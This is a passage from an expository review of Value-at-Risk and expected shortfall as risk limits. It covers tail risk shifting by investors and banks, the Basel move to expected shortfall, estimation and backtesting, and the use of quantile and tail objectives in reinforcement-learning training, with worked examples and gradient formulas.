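They also argue that an investor who accounts for the drops suffers less from the problem that Basak and Shapiro identified. Before the final date, this investor is wealthier than an investor with no limit over a wider range of bad market conditions. But in their figures, final wealth in the unprotected outcomes is 18% lower than with no limit, compared with 11% lower when the market charges no premium for drops.

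Sudden drops can also weaken a limit that traders recalculate continually. A stock that crashes once in ten years on average has about a 0.4% chance of crashing in any two-week window. Because that chance is below 1%, VaR at the 0.99 level may reflect only the stock's ordinary movements. If an asset's ordinary movements are small, as they are for a currency with a fixed exchange rate, the limit allows a very large position.

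A limit can also raise risk-taking when volatility changes. Barucci and Cosso apply a continually recalculated limit to a stock that becomes more volatile as its price falls and may end up worthless. They consider investors slightly more cautious than one with logarithmic utility. For most of the prices and parameters they try, these investors hold more of the stock when the limit isn't binding than they would with no limit.

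Their formulas suggest a reason. In this model, the stock offers a better return for its risk when its price is high. A cautious investor normally holds a little less of it, to have more money when the price is low and opportunities are poor. The limit binds mainly when the price is high and volatility is low. It makes those times less profitable, which weakens the investor's reason to hold less stock. The effect is small for the investors they study, and it reverses when default is very likely. Barucci and Cosso also describe earlier work by Leippold and co-authors, who found examples in which a recalculated limit leads banks to take larger positions when volatility is high.

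### Portfolios whose losses have the same shape

VaR and ES select the same portfolio when losses are normal or elliptical because all the available portfolios then have losses of the same shape. Gach and Hochgerner (2026), in *On the Asymptotic Shape of Quantile Surfaces*, describe elliptical distributions as stretched and shifted versions of a distribution that looks the same in every direction. A portfolio with fixed holdings picks out one direction, so its loss has the form

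Y = μ + sZ.

Here Z has the same distribution for every portfolio, and the holdings affect only the average loss μ and the scale s. (Z has an average of 0.) It follows that

VaR_p(Y) = μ + s × VaR_p(Z) and ES_p(Y) = μ + s × ES_p(Z).

The variance, if it exists, is s² times a constant. Among portfolios with the same average loss, minimising VaR, ES or variance therefore selects the one with the smallest s, for any p above 0.5. If the average loss also varies, the choices may differ. ES puts more weight on s than VaR does at the same level, so someone minimising ES will give up more average return to reduce s.

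Heavy tails alone don't break this agreement. Student's t distribution has much heavier tails than the normal distribution, yet its multivariate form is elliptical. The agreement fails when the investor can change the shape of Z, for example by selling options. Basak and Shapiro's investor does this by trading ordinary stocks so that final wealth looks like an option's payoff. The cap on π prevents such a change over a short window, because the model holds π fixed, which makes log wealth normally distributed.

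Share prices are often modelled as log-normal, meaning their logarithms are normally distributed. Portfolios of such shares are not elliptical, and the shape of their losses changes with the holdings. Daníelsson and colleagues' result on subadditivity doesn't cover them either, since log-normal tails are thinner than power-law tails. A September 2026 paper by Gach and Hochgerner fills part of this gap for portfolios with fixed, positive holdings.

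They prove that VaR is a convex function of the holdings far enough into the loss tail, so blending two portfolios never gives a higher VaR than the weighted average of their VaRs. Subadditivity follows. The proof covers any number of assets if the correlations between their log prices aren't too high. For stronger correlations, they prove it for two assets.

Their other result bears directly on risk shifting. Let u stand for the holdings. Deep in the loss tail, the quantile of the portfolio's value is approximately c(α) × s(u), where c depends only on the level α and s only on the holdings. The holdings that are best at one level are then nearly best at every level further out, so minimising VaR at one such level also reduces the losses beyond it. For two assets whose log prices have variances A₁₁ and A₂₂ and covariance A₁₂, the best share to put in the first is

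(A₂₂ − A₁₂) / (A₁₁ + A₂₂ − 2A₁₂).

If two assets have volatilities of 20% and 40% and a correlation of 0.25, an investor would put 87.5% in the less volatile asset. If the correlation were above 0.5, the investor would put everything in that asset.

It is less clear how far into the tail an investor has to go. Gach and Hochgerner give a condition that guarantees the right curvature, though they say the condition is not sharp. If each of these two assets has a median price equal to its starting price, the condition holds only at losses beyond about 48% for an even split and about 87% for the best split.

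Basak and Shapiro also use log-normal prices, but in their example the limit makes the worst losses larger. Their investor can adjust the holdings at every moment, whereas Gach and Hochgerner's investor chooses them once.

### Conditions for risk shifting

Four conditions favour risk shifting, although a limit can have other bad effects without them.

An investor accepts larger tail losses only in return for some gain. Basak and Shapiro's investor gains the money saved by not insuring against the outcomes that are most expensive to insure. This investor still dislikes large losses, which is one reason the worst ones grow by only 1% to 10%. A trader who keeps the profits but doesn't bear ruinous losses has a stronger motive to accept tail risk. *The danger of ignoring trader behaviour in risk management* reports John Armstrong and Damiano Brigo's finding that neither VaR nor ES limits restrain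 traders who seek risk.

The investor also needs enough freedom to reshape the distribution of losses. Options and active trading provide this freedom, but elliptical portfolios with fixed holdings don't, and neither do log-normal ones deep in the tail. A rule that restricts what a trader may hold can therefore prevent risk shifting without changing the VaR limit.

An investor who knows the confidence level, and knows it is fixed, also knows what share of outcomes to leave unprotected. In Basak and Shapiro's solution, p and the distribution of ξ determine the cutoff exactly. If the investor knew only that the supervisor would pick a level between 0.99 and 0.999, they would have to protect 99.9% of outcomes to be sure of complying. The remaining 0.1% would still be unprotected, and Zhang and colleagues' example shows how easily an investor can misjudge where such a cutoff lies.

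Infrequent recalculation gives the investor time to gamble between checks. Shi and Werker's investor has that time within each period, but the trader in Cuoco, He and Isaenko's model has none. Barucci and Cosso's result is an exception, because their limit applies at every moment and still leads some investors to hold more of the risky stock. The extra risk in their model comes from this larger holding, not from rearranging losses around the quantile.

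## Evidence of risk shifting in portfolios and banks

The clearest measurements of how minimising VaR affects the tail come from bond portfolios. Bonds occasionally default, so changing the mix of bonds can alter the shape of the loss distribution as well as its scale. Evidence about real banks is harder to get because banks seldom publish their positions and very large losses are rare.

### Optimised bond portfolios

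Sarykalin and colleagues report an experiment by Larsen and co-authors on a credit portfolio with 20,000 simulated scenarios. An algorithm adjusted the holdings step by step to reduce VaR at the 0.99 level, and ES rose as VaR fell. By the end, the average loss over the worst 1% of scenarios was about 16% higher than in the portfolio that minimises ES.

Sarykalin and colleagues saw the same pattern with ten bonds and 1,000 scenarios. They built one portfolio to minimise ES at the 0.99 level and another to minimise VaR, with the same required return. They measured both risks relative to the average loss. The table gives losses as percentages of the portfolio's value.

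| Measure | Portfolio minimising ES | Portfolio minimising VaR |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| ES at 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Largest loss | 1.33 | 1.48 |

They write that the VaR-minimising portfolio's largest loss is about 20% larger than the other portfolio's, but their detailed results give 11.6%. Its ES is 13% higher. These percentages look large partly because both portfolios gain about 2.9% on average, which offsets most of the loss in bad outcomes. Measured from that average gain, the largest loss is only 3.6% worse and ES 2.6% worse.

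Both the 16% and the 20% compare the VaR-minimising portfolio with the ES-minimising one. The latter has the lowest possible ES by definition, so only the size of the gap is informative. Neither figure compares the VaR-minimising portfolio with the portfolio before optimisation, which may have had a worse tail than either optimised portfolio. The rise in ES while Larsen's algorithm ran doesn't show that optimisation worsened the original tail, because the algorithm starts by minimising ES, which then can't fall any further.

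A quantile objective can also do well in the tail. In another case study, Sarykalin and colleagues hedged a lender's pipeline of new mortgages with mortgage-backed securities and options on Treasury futures. They compared five objectives, fitting each hedge to 900 scenarios, testing it on 100 others, and repeating this until they had tested it on all 1,000. Minimising the distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles of the hedging error gave the lowest VaR, the lowest ES and the smallest maximum loss. The hedge that minimised ES had almost the same maximum loss, and the one that minimised the standard deviation did worst. But relative to each hedge's own average result, the ES hedge had a thinner tail than the quantile hedge.

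In *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution*, Baruník, Sárkány and Janásek (2026) used daily returns on eleven portfolios, including the whole stock market, particular industries and common investment styles, to train three strategies to raise the 10%, 50% or 90% quantile of an investor's payoff. The strategy aimed at the 10% quantile, which is close to minimising VaR at 0.90, had the mildest ES and the smallest falls from a previous peak on data from after the fitting period. It made the deepest cuts in holdings whose own worst losses had recently grown. The strategy could only reweight ordinary holdings, which leaves little scope for risk shifting. The study doesn't include a strategy that minimises ES, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

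### Selling protection beyond the quantile

With options, a bank can shape its losses much more precisely. The economist Jón Daníelsson described a trade that exploits this in *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001), and Danielsson (2025), in *Risk Measures*, a set of lecture slides, explains it again. The bank first buys a put option, which pays out when the portfolio loses more than some set amount, and picks an amount close to the VaR it would like to report. It then sells a put that pays out only for losses beyond its current VaR. (In the 2001 version the bank sells a call, which would not have the effect he describes.)

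Suppose a bank's portfolio loses nothing in 97% of outcomes, 10 in 2.5% and 30 in 0.5%. Its VaR at 0.99 is 10. The bank buys a put that covers losses beyond 4, which pays 6 when the portfolio loses 10 and 26 when it loses 30. If options cost their average payout, this put costs 0.28. A put that covers only losses beyond 16 pays 14 when the portfolio loses 30, so it sells for 0.07. The bank can pay for the first put by selling four of the second.

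| Position | Loss in 97% of outcomes | Loss in 2.5% | Loss in 0.5% | VaR at 0.99 | ES at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No options | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Buy one put, sell one deeper put | 0.21 | 4.21 | 18.21 | 4.21 | 11.21 |
| Buy one put, sell four deeper puts | 0 | 4 | 60 | 4 | 32 |

With four deeper puts, VaR falls by 60% and the worst loss doubles. The average loss is 0.4 in all three rows, so the bank has moved a fixed amount of loss past the quantile, as the theory predicts.

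In the middle row, the bank buys one put and sells one deeper put. This also reduces its worst loss, from 30 to about 18, because the put it buys always pays at least as much as the one it sells. Danielsson describes the same one-for-one trade but says that it fattens the tail. That happens only if the bank sells enough of the deeper puts, and wanting free protection gives it a reason to do so. At the prices used here, the trade doesn't change average profit. Danielsson expects average profit to fall, because the deeper put sells for less than the other one costs. It would fall if options cost more than they pay out on average.

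An earlier paper, *Optimal Risk Management Using Options*, studies how a bank that only buys put options can minimise VaR, and finds that the best strike price doesn't depend on how much the bank is willing to spend. The danger comes from selling options, because a bank that only buys them adds at most their cost to the losses it would have had anyway.

Danielsson thinks such trades would be very hard to spot because a large bank holds many options for ordinary reasons. In 2001 he pointed out that the trade is legal under a rule that controls one quantile. His example shows that a bank could do this cheaply, but he doesn't document a bank that did.

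### Tail risk under the Basel rules

Trading losses in 2008 reached $5.9 billion at Bank of America, £8.5 billion at Royal Bank of Scotland and 25.8 billion Swiss francs at UBS, which made the question of what the rules allowed urgent. The Basel rules at the time required banks to calculate VaR and to run stress tests, which estimate what a portfolio would lose in a particular crisis.

*Bank regulation and stability* (Alexander, Baptista and Yan, 2012) examined whether a bank could satisfy both requirements and still take substantial tail risk without having to hold more capital. The bank in the paper divides its money between Treasury bills, government bonds, corporate bonds and six portfolios of shares, grouped by company size and by the ratio of book value to market value, and cannot trade options.

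They calculated VaR and ES by historical simulation, a method popular with banks that applies past returns to current holdings. For the stress tests they used the 1987 stock market crash and the September 2001 attacks, the two historical events that banks used most often, according to a survey. They then looked for portfolios that met the limits but had a high ES.

No fixed limit on VaR excluded every portfolio with substantial tail risk while still allowing a wide range of expected returns. A limit that varied with the required return did better on both counts, but still allowed some portfolios with substantial tail risk. Limits on stress losses were less effective than the VaR limit, and even combining the two allowed substantial tail risk. Adding the Asian crisis of 1997 and the Russian crisis of 1998 to the stress tests did not remove the problem, and neither did a larger choice of shares.

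This is good evidence of a gap in the rules, because the assets are ordinary and banks used these methods. It's weaker evidence about what caused the 2008 losses. Alexander and colleagues solved an allocation problem and did not observe what banks held, so a real bank may not have wanted to use the gap, or may have taken the same risks without a VaR rule. They also set a demanding standard, holding that the rules deserve unqualified approval only if the limits fully control tail risk in simple settings like this one.

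### Under-reporting and risk shifting in real banks

The evidence that banks under-report VaR is much stronger than the evidence that they respond to VaR rules by moving losses into the tail. The two are easy to confuse because both leave a bank with larger losses than one would expect from its reported VaR. But a bank can under-report without changing its positions, by calculating VaR in a way that gives a lower number.

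JP Morgan's Chief Investment Office is the best-known case of a change in the VaR calculation. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the bank adopted a new method for the office's VaR in the first quarter of 2012 but disclosed this only on 10 May, in the conference call that revealed a $2 billion trading loss. Danielsson puts the final loss at $5.8 billion. He reports that the office's VaR had exceeded $95 million, when the target for the whole bank was $125 million, and that the person in charge of the VaR calculation sent colleagues an email with the subject "Optimising regulatory capital". The office's positions turned out to be far riskier than the bank had believed, but the change of method does not prove that a VaR limit pushed the traders towards them.

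Evidence from larger groups of banks is consistent with this. Banks with little equity have the most to gain from a low VaR, because it reduces the capital they need. They have been about 30% less likely than other banks to make conservative modelling choices, such as using more past data than the rules require. This evidence is direct because it concerns the models themselves, but it is still a correlation, and banks short of equity may differ from others in ways that also affect their models, such as how much they spend on risk management.

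Supervisors check a bank's VaR by counting the days on which it loses more than that amount. Under the Basel test, a bank stays in the "green zone" if this happens on fewer than five days out of 250. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, argue that the test lets banks under-report VaR, and by more when their losses have a heavier tail. By their formula, a bank whose losses have a tail index of 3 (the probability of a loss above x shrinks like x^−3) can understate VaR by 6% and still have the intended 89% chance of a green result. With a tail index of 2, it can understate VaR by 10%.

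These figures come from an approximation that overstates how far a bank can under-report. If daily losses are independent, a bank that reports its true VaR has exactly that 89% chance, and any lower report reduces it. Understating VaR by 6% or 10% in the two cases would lower the chance to about 80%. Heavier tails do let a bank under-report more for the same reduction in that chance, so a bank that wants to under-report also has a reason to take on tail risk. This link is theoretical, and Danielsson and Zhou did not test whether banks act on it.

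Direct evidence of risk shifting would compare a bank's positions before and after a VaR rule took effect with those of similar institutions outside the rule. The closest evidence comes from the Volcker Rule, which restricts trading for a bank's own profit. US banks' trading books had large exposures to share prices, even on desks that traded bonds, and the banks removed these exposures after regulators finalised the rule. This shows that trading books respond to regulation, but the Volcker Rule restricts banks' activities and doesn't limit a quantile of losses, so it isn't a direct test of risk shifting under VaR.

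Daníelsson cites the Russian crisis of 1998 as a case where VaR limits caused harm. Volatility rose from 16 to 40 for some assets, which put many institutions over their limits at once. They all sold volatile assets for safer ones, which pushed prices down further and made buyers harder to find. He thinks the limits made extreme losses more likely for the market as a whole, even though each institution was reducing its own risk. However, he acknowledges that banks would have sold in a crisis anyway, and that similar forced selling worsened the crash of 1987, when regulation played no direct part.

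### The change from VaR to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee gave little explanation when its later reforms, known as Basel III, replaced VaR at 99% with ES at 97.5%. The only reason in its proposals was that ES captures the tail better, as Danielsson and Zhou noted while the change was still under discussion. They saw a stronger argument in the fact that ES is harder to manipulate, and suggested that VaR multiplied by a constant would otherwise do as well. (They also found ES harder to estimate accurately.)

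VaR at 0.99 and ES at 0.975 are nearly equal for many portfolios. For normal losses with mean zero, they are 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. If the tail follows a power law with an index of 3, ES is about 10% higher than VaR. Danielsson concludes that the change from VaR to ES has no practical consequence and that its justification "appears just political".

His conclusion fits a portfolio that nobody has built around the measure, but not his own option trade. In the example above, selling four deeper puts cuts the bank's VaR at 0.99 from 10 to 4 but raises its ES at 0.975 from 14 to 15.2. The old rule, based on VaR, would therefore have lowered the bank's capital charge even though the trade doubled its worst loss. The new rule, based on ES, would raise the charge slightly.

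Banks have been slow to switch, so it will take time to learn how much this matters in practice. When new US tariffs caused turmoil in markets in 2025, banks were still calculating their trading capital from the sum of two VaR measures, according to *Tariff turbulence piles pressure on banks' VAR models*.

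## What expected shortfall corrects and what it leaves open

A bank that must report expected shortfall (ES) gains nothing by moving a fixed amount of loss past the quantile, because ES includes the losses there. ES is also much easier to minimise than VaR. But ES only averages the losses in the tail, so someone who cares little about enormous losses can still exploit it.

### A formula that makes ES easy to minimise

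The definition of ES seems to require finding VaR first and then averaging the losses beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids this:

ES_p(Y) = min over c of { c + E[(Y − c)+] / (1 − p) }.

Here (Y − c)+ is the amount by which the loss exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. One can think of c as money set aside in advance, with a charge of 1/(1 − p) for each unit of loss it fails to cover. Setting aside one more unit costs 1 and saves P(Y > c) / (1 − p) on average. This is worth doing as long as P(Y > c) is greater than 1 − p, so the best c is VaR. The calculation therefore gives both VaR and expected shortfall.

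In the earlier example of 100 outcomes, 95 lose 1, four lose 10 and one loses 1,000. At p = 0.95, the charge is 20 per unit. With c = 0 the expression equals 20 × 11.35 = 227. With c = 1 it is 1 + (4 × 9 + 999) / 5 = 208, and with c = 20 it is 20 + 980 / 5 = 216. The minimum is 208, the ES found before. Every c from 1 to 10 gives this minimum, and the smallest of these is VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a smooth distribution to keep the proof simple, but the formula also works for discrete losses like these.

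ES is a convex function of the decision whenever the loss is, as it is for a portfolio with fixed holdings. This is because the expression in braces in the formula is convex in the decision and c together, and minimising over c preserves convexity. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a poor solution.

VaR has no such guarantee. Suppose a lender divides 100 between the two independent loans from the first section, each with a 4% chance of defaulting. VaR at 0.95 is 0 if one borrower gets all the money, but 50 if each gets half. An algorithm that starts with 40 in one loan and 60 in the other, and reduces VaR in small steps, will move everything into the second loan. If it reduced ES instead, it would move towards an even split, where ES is lowest.

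With q equally likely scenarios and a loss that is linear in the holdings, minimising ES becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly even when it is very large. The programme minimises c + (u₁ + … + u_q) / (q(1 − p)), where each u_k must be at least 0 and at least the loss in scenario k minus c. The ease of minimising ES also helped it spread beyond finance, including to the training of AI systems. Since ES is never below VaR, a limit on ES enforces the same limit on VaR.

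### Where the minimiser of ES puts the losses

The seller in the earlier example must take on an average loss of at least x0. If every outcome has the same price, no plan can have an ES below x0, because the average loss in the worst outcomes is at least the average loss across all outcomes. Losing x0 in every outcome achieves this minimum. With x0 = 1, a seller who minimised VaR by losing 20 in 5% of outcomes would minimise ES by losing 1 in every outcome.

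Moderately unequal prices don't change this. ES at level p is the highest average loss obtainable by reweighting the outcomes so that no outcome's weight exceeds 1/(1 − p) times its probability. The pricing density γ is one such reweighting if it never exceeds 1/(1 − p), which is 20 at the 0.95 level. ES is then at least E[γg], which must be at least x0, and the even spread is again best. If γ exceeds 20 and nothing limits the seller's losses, Embrechts and colleagues prove that the problem has no solution, since the seller can make ES as low as they like, just as with VaR.

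With a cap on losses, a solution exists, but it may resemble the VaR solution. The seller takes the full permitted loss where γ is above some cutoff and a smaller loss where γ is below it. Suppose γ is 30 in 1% of outcomes and about 0.71 in the rest, x0 is 1, and the loss in any outcome is capped at 2.

| Plan | Loss in the most expensive 1% | Loss in another 4% | Loss in the other 95% | VaR at 0.95 | ES at 0.95 |
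|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimise VaR | 2 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2 |
| Minimise ES | 2 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

Minimising VaR and minimising ES both result in the full loss of 2 in the most expensive 1% of outcomes. Minimising VaR extends that loss to a further 4% of outcomes in exchange for a small gain elsewhere. Minimising ES does not, and the reported ES of 0.86 includes the large loss.

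A firm that already faces a loss X and can afford to insure only part of it also chooses different cover under VaR and ES. It tends to leave the largest losses uncovered under VaR, whereas under ES the choice of outcomes to leave fully uncovered depends only on the price per unit of cover, not on the size of the loss. Suppose the firm faces the 100 outcomes above and has 1.35 to spend on fairly priced cover. To minimise VaR, it insures everything except the loss of 1,000, which brings VaR to 0 and ES to 200. To minimise ES, it can spend the whole sum on reducing the largest loss to 865, which leaves VaR at 1 and lowers ES to 181.

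ES would also fall to 181 if the four losses of 10 fell to 1 and the largest loss fell only to 901. Moving loss around within the tail does not change ES as long as the same outcomes remain the worst 5%.

### A limit on expected losses

Basak and Shapiro proposed a related remedy for the investor who protects ordinary outcomes at the expense of the worst ones. The investor must keep the market price of the shortfall below a floor F within some amount ε:

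E[ξ(F − W)+] ≤ ε.

As before, W is final wealth and ξ is the discounted pricing density. The left side is today's cost of insuring the whole shortfall. Unlike ES, this limit uses a fixed floor instead of a quantile and gives more weight to outcomes that are expensive to insure. Basak and Shapiro report that a limit on the plain average shortfall gives a solution with much the same structure.

The investor still leaves the most expensive outcomes below the floor, but now partially protects them. The last column below shows the solution to their equations for the earlier example, with F = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

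| | No limit | VaR limit at 0.99 | Limit on expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Chance of ending below 0.9 | 28% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% | 0.605 | 0.647 | 0.35 |

Under the limit on expected losses, the investor falls below the floor more often than under the VaR limit but loses about half as much in the worst 1% of outcomes. Median wealth is almost the same under both. The comparison slightly favours the limit on expected losses, because insuring the shortfall would cost 0.014 under the VaR limit and 0.01 under the limit on expected losses.

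The late gambling on stocks also disappears, because final wealth no longer jumps at the edge of the protected outcomes. Basak and Shapiro prove that an investor under the new limit never holds a larger share of wealth in stocks than one with no limit. Across the cases in their main table, losses in the worst outcomes are between about 1 and 16 times as large under the VaR limit as under the new one.

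### Traders who care little about ruin

Basak and Shapiro's investor dislikes large losses even when no rule limits them. A trader who collects a bonus in good years and at worst loses the job may not, since losing a billion is no worse for the trader than losing ten million. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, model these preferences with a utility function whose penalty for a loss x grows no faster than x^η, for some η below 1. They prove that if γ has no upper bound, a single ES or VaR limit at the end of the period doesn't lower the expected utility the trader can attain.

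The proof uses a bet with two results. The trader makes a moderate gain in nearly every outcome and ends with a very large debt in the outcomes where stocks do worst, which have total probability a. As a shrinks, the debt can grow in proportion to 1/a without changing ES. The expected penalty for the debt is proportional to a × (1/a)^η, which goes to zero. Armstrong and Brigo's *Rogue traders versus value-at-risk and expected shortfall* gives a shorter proof for the Black–Scholes model, where γ has no upper bound as long as the average stock return exceeds the interest rate.

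Their formulas also show how extreme the bets must be. Suppose the trader starts with 1, the interest rate is zero, the horizon is one year and stocks return 0.4 times their volatility. The trader's average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes may not exceed 0.5.

| Wealth in ordinary outcomes | Probability of the debt | Size of the debt | ES at 0.95 | Average squared debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.19% | 15 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
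| 1.2 | 0.0007% | 4,900 | 0.5 | 170 |
| 1.5 | 0.0000004% | 14 million | 0.5 | 700,000 |

Nobody would take the other side of the bets in the lower two rows, because the trader obviously couldn't pay. The theorem relies on such bets, so it overstates the risks a trader could take. But the bet in the top row isn't absurd for a trader at a large bank, and it risks 15 times the starting capital for a gain of 10%.

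As a remedy, Armstrong and Brigo propose limiting the average of the loss raised to some power greater than 1, such as its square. Under that limit, debts become less acceptable as they get larger and rarer, and a trader can no longer raise expected utility without bound.

Switching to another coherent measure may not help. Under any coherent measure, risk scales in proportion to the size of a bet, so a trader who finds a costless bet with a measured risk of zero can scale it up indefinitely and the measured risk will stay at zero. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020) report in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* that Armstrong and Brigo showed in another paper that a single limit based on a coherent measure fails exactly when such a bet exists.

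Applying the limit continually works better, as it does for traders who dislike risk. Armstrong and colleagues consider a trader who can hold only a stock and a bond. The risk manager recalculates VaR or ES continually over a short window, much as in Cuoco, He and Isaenko's model. With a zero interest rate, a limit at the 0.99 level restrains the trader if the stock's Sharpe ratio, its average return above the interest rate divided by its volatility, is below

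2.33 / √Δ for VaR, or 2.67 / √Δ for ES,

where Δ is the length of the window in years. Their example uses a window of 30 trading days out of 250, which gives thresholds of 6.7 and 7.7. The stock's Sharpe ratio is 0.6, so either limit works easily.

Below the threshold, the limit caps how much stock the trader can hold. The trader can no longer build the two-result bet by trading, because that requires an enormous position when the deadline is near and the stock price is close to the dividing line. The trader still gambles within the cap, and in the simulations holds as much stock as the rule allows whenever wealth is negative. If the permitted ES is above about 130% of the starting capital, a risk-averse manager would rather have kept the money in cash.

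Traders can still get around an expected shortfall (ES) limit by using derivatives. Instead of building a large stock position, a trader can place the same bet with a derivative and stay well within the limit. If the market moves and the position nears the limit, the trader can swap the derivative for a new one that is again well within it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a trader can reach any level of expected utility this way while complying at every moment. For traders who deal in derivatives, they suggest limits based on a power of the loss, or stress tests.

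### Estimating and checking ES

ES is harder to estimate than VaR because it depends on the largest losses, and a sample contains few of them. If losses have a power-law tail with index θ > 2, Danielsson and Zhou show that in large samples the relative variance of the ES estimate is 2(θ − 1) / (θ − 2) times that of VaR at the same level. They find an average index of 3.31 for US stocks, so ES would need about 3.5 times as many observations as VaR for the same relative accuracy.

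Sarykalin and colleagues object to comparing VaR and ES at the same level, because the two then describe different parts of the distribution. Comparing them at the old and new Basel levels, 99% for VaR and 97.5% for ES, is fairer because these give similar numbers. At those levels the ratio falls to about 1.4, and ES becomes more accurate than VaR if θ is above 6.

In real data, the gap between the estimation errors of VaR and ES is smaller, even at the same confidence level. Danielsson and Zhou resampled daily stock returns from 1926 to 2014 and measured how much the estimates at 0.99 varied. With 5,000 days of data, the standard error was 7% for VaR and 9% for ES. With 300 days, it was 21% for VaR and 16% for ES, but the worst 1% of 300 days is only three observations, so neither estimate is very reliable.

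Some researchers suspect that losses from operational failures and climate damage are so heavy-tailed that their average is infinite. ES is infinite for such losses too, but an ES computed from past data will still be finite. Embrechts and colleagues warn that minimising this finite estimate may be as problematic as minimising VaR.

Checking a forecast of ES is also difficult. A scoring rule can rank forecasters of VaR because, on average, it gives its best score to the true value. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if such a rule exists, and ES isn't elicitable. Suppose one process always loses 1, and another loses 5 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. Both have an ES of 1 at the 0.95 level, so a scoring rule for ES would have to give its best average score to a forecast of 1 for both. It would then do the same when a coin toss decides which process runs, even though the ES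 of that mixture is 1.4.

The fact that ES is not elicitable on its own matters less than it may appear. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, cite an argument by Acerbi and Székely that elicitability matters for comparing forecasting methods but not for testing a single one. Later work found that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair. Emmer and colleagues also suggest a simple test that approximates ES by the average of VaR at four levels. For ES at 0.95, these are 0.95, 0.9625, 0.975 and 0.9875. If observed losses exceed the VaR at each level about as often as expected, the ES forecast is probably reasonable. They also recommend inspecting the largest losses by hand.

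That inspection is essential. In the example with 100 outcomes, VaR at the four levels is 1, 10, 10 and 10, which averages 7.75, while the true ES is 208. Almost all of the difference comes from the one outcome beyond the last level. The Basel Committee's version of the test, which counts losses beyond VaR at 97.5% and 99%, would not detect it either. Emmer and colleagues concede that ES needs more data to validate than VaR, but still consider it the best measure for practical use.

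### Other ways to limit the tail

Several alternatives distinguish between tails with the same ES. The table compares two sets of 100 outcomes, each with 95 losses of 1. In one set, the other five losses are 208 each. In the other, they are four losses of 10 and one of 1,000.

| Measure | Five losses of 208 | Four losses of 10, one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| VaR at 0.99 | 208 | 10 |
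| ES at 0.95 | 208 | 208 |
| Average of ES at 0.95 and 0.99 | 208 | 604 |
| Expectile at 0.95 | 104.5 | 162 |
| Average squared loss | 2,164 | 10,005 |
| Largest loss | 208 | 1,000 |

Adding a VaR limit at a higher level can backfire, because the set with the worst single outcome has a far lower VaR at 0.99. The seller in the earlier example gets VaR at 0.95 down to 0 by losing 20 in 5% of outcomes. If a regulator also limits VaR at 0.99 to 10, the seller can lose only 10 in 4% of outcomes and has to lose 60 in the last 1% to keep the average loss at 1. Measuring VaR at more levels describes a given distribution better, but it doesn't limit losses beyond the highest level.

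A mixture of ES levels is still coherent and convex, and the formula above still applies, with a separate c for each level. In an equal mixture of 0.95 and 0.99, each unit of loss in the worst 1% counts six times as much as one in the next 4%. Redistributing losses within the worst 1% still makes no difference if their average stays the same.

The expectile, a less familiar alternative, is the number e at which p times the average excess of the loss over e equals (1 − p) times the average amount by which the loss falls short of e. Emmer and colleagues report that expectiles are the only measures based on the loss distribution alone that are both coherent and elicitable. They don't recommend expectiles as a general replacement for ES, because expectiles are less intuitive and may miss concentrations of risk when losses depend on each other in non-linear ways.

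A limit on the largest possible loss rules out rare enormous debts. It is Basak and Shapiro's limit with ε = 0, which amounts to portfolio insurance. But data can't establish the largest possible loss, since a larger one may not have happened yet, and in many models no largest loss exists. In practice, the limit applies only to the scenarios somebody has thought of.

The remaining option is to restrict how far a decision's distribution of outcomes may depart from a reference, such as the distribution under current practice. If no outcome may become more than twice as likely as under the reference, the probability of any disaster can at most double, whether or not anyone measures it. The protection depends on the reference, because dangers already present in current practice can remain.

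It also depends on how one measures the distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in a hundred, while scaling down all other probabilities proportionally, gives a divergence of only about 0.08. A limit on the divergence can therefore allow the probability of a rare loss to increase ten-thousandfold.

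## Quantile and tail objectives in training AI systems

Developers use reinforcement learning to train many AI agents and for much of the later training of language models. A policy, usually a neural network, chooses actions, which for a language model are the words of a response. Each episode, such as one drive around a simulated course or one answer to a prompt, is scored at the end on how well it went. Training normally adjusts the network to raise the average score. A developer who worries about rare bad episodes can instead use the risk measures from finance as training objectives, with almost no changes.

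### Gradients for the average, the quantile and ES

Let Y be the loss of an episode, either the negative of its reward or a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. Training needs the gradient of the objective, which gives the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the objective fastest. Write s for the gradient of the log-probability of the actions in an episode, so that moving the parameters along s makes those actions more likely. For the average loss,

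∇E[Y] = E[Y × s].

The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, averages Y × s over them and moves the parameters the opposite way.

The algorithm maximises reward while limiting the average cost. It multiplies the cost by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward, raising λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise.

For a quantile objective, let q be VaR at level p and f(q) the probability density of the loss at q. The probability of a loss above q has to stay at 1 − p as the parameters change. If a change makes losses above the old q less likely, q therefore falls. This gives

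∇VaR_p(Y) = E[1{Y > q} × s] / f(q),

where 1{Y > q} is 1 for an episode in the tail and 0 for any other.

The gradient of ES follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Small changes in c make no difference at the minimum, where c equals q, so only the average excess over q matters:

∇ES_p(Y) = E[(Y − q)+ × s] / (1 − p).

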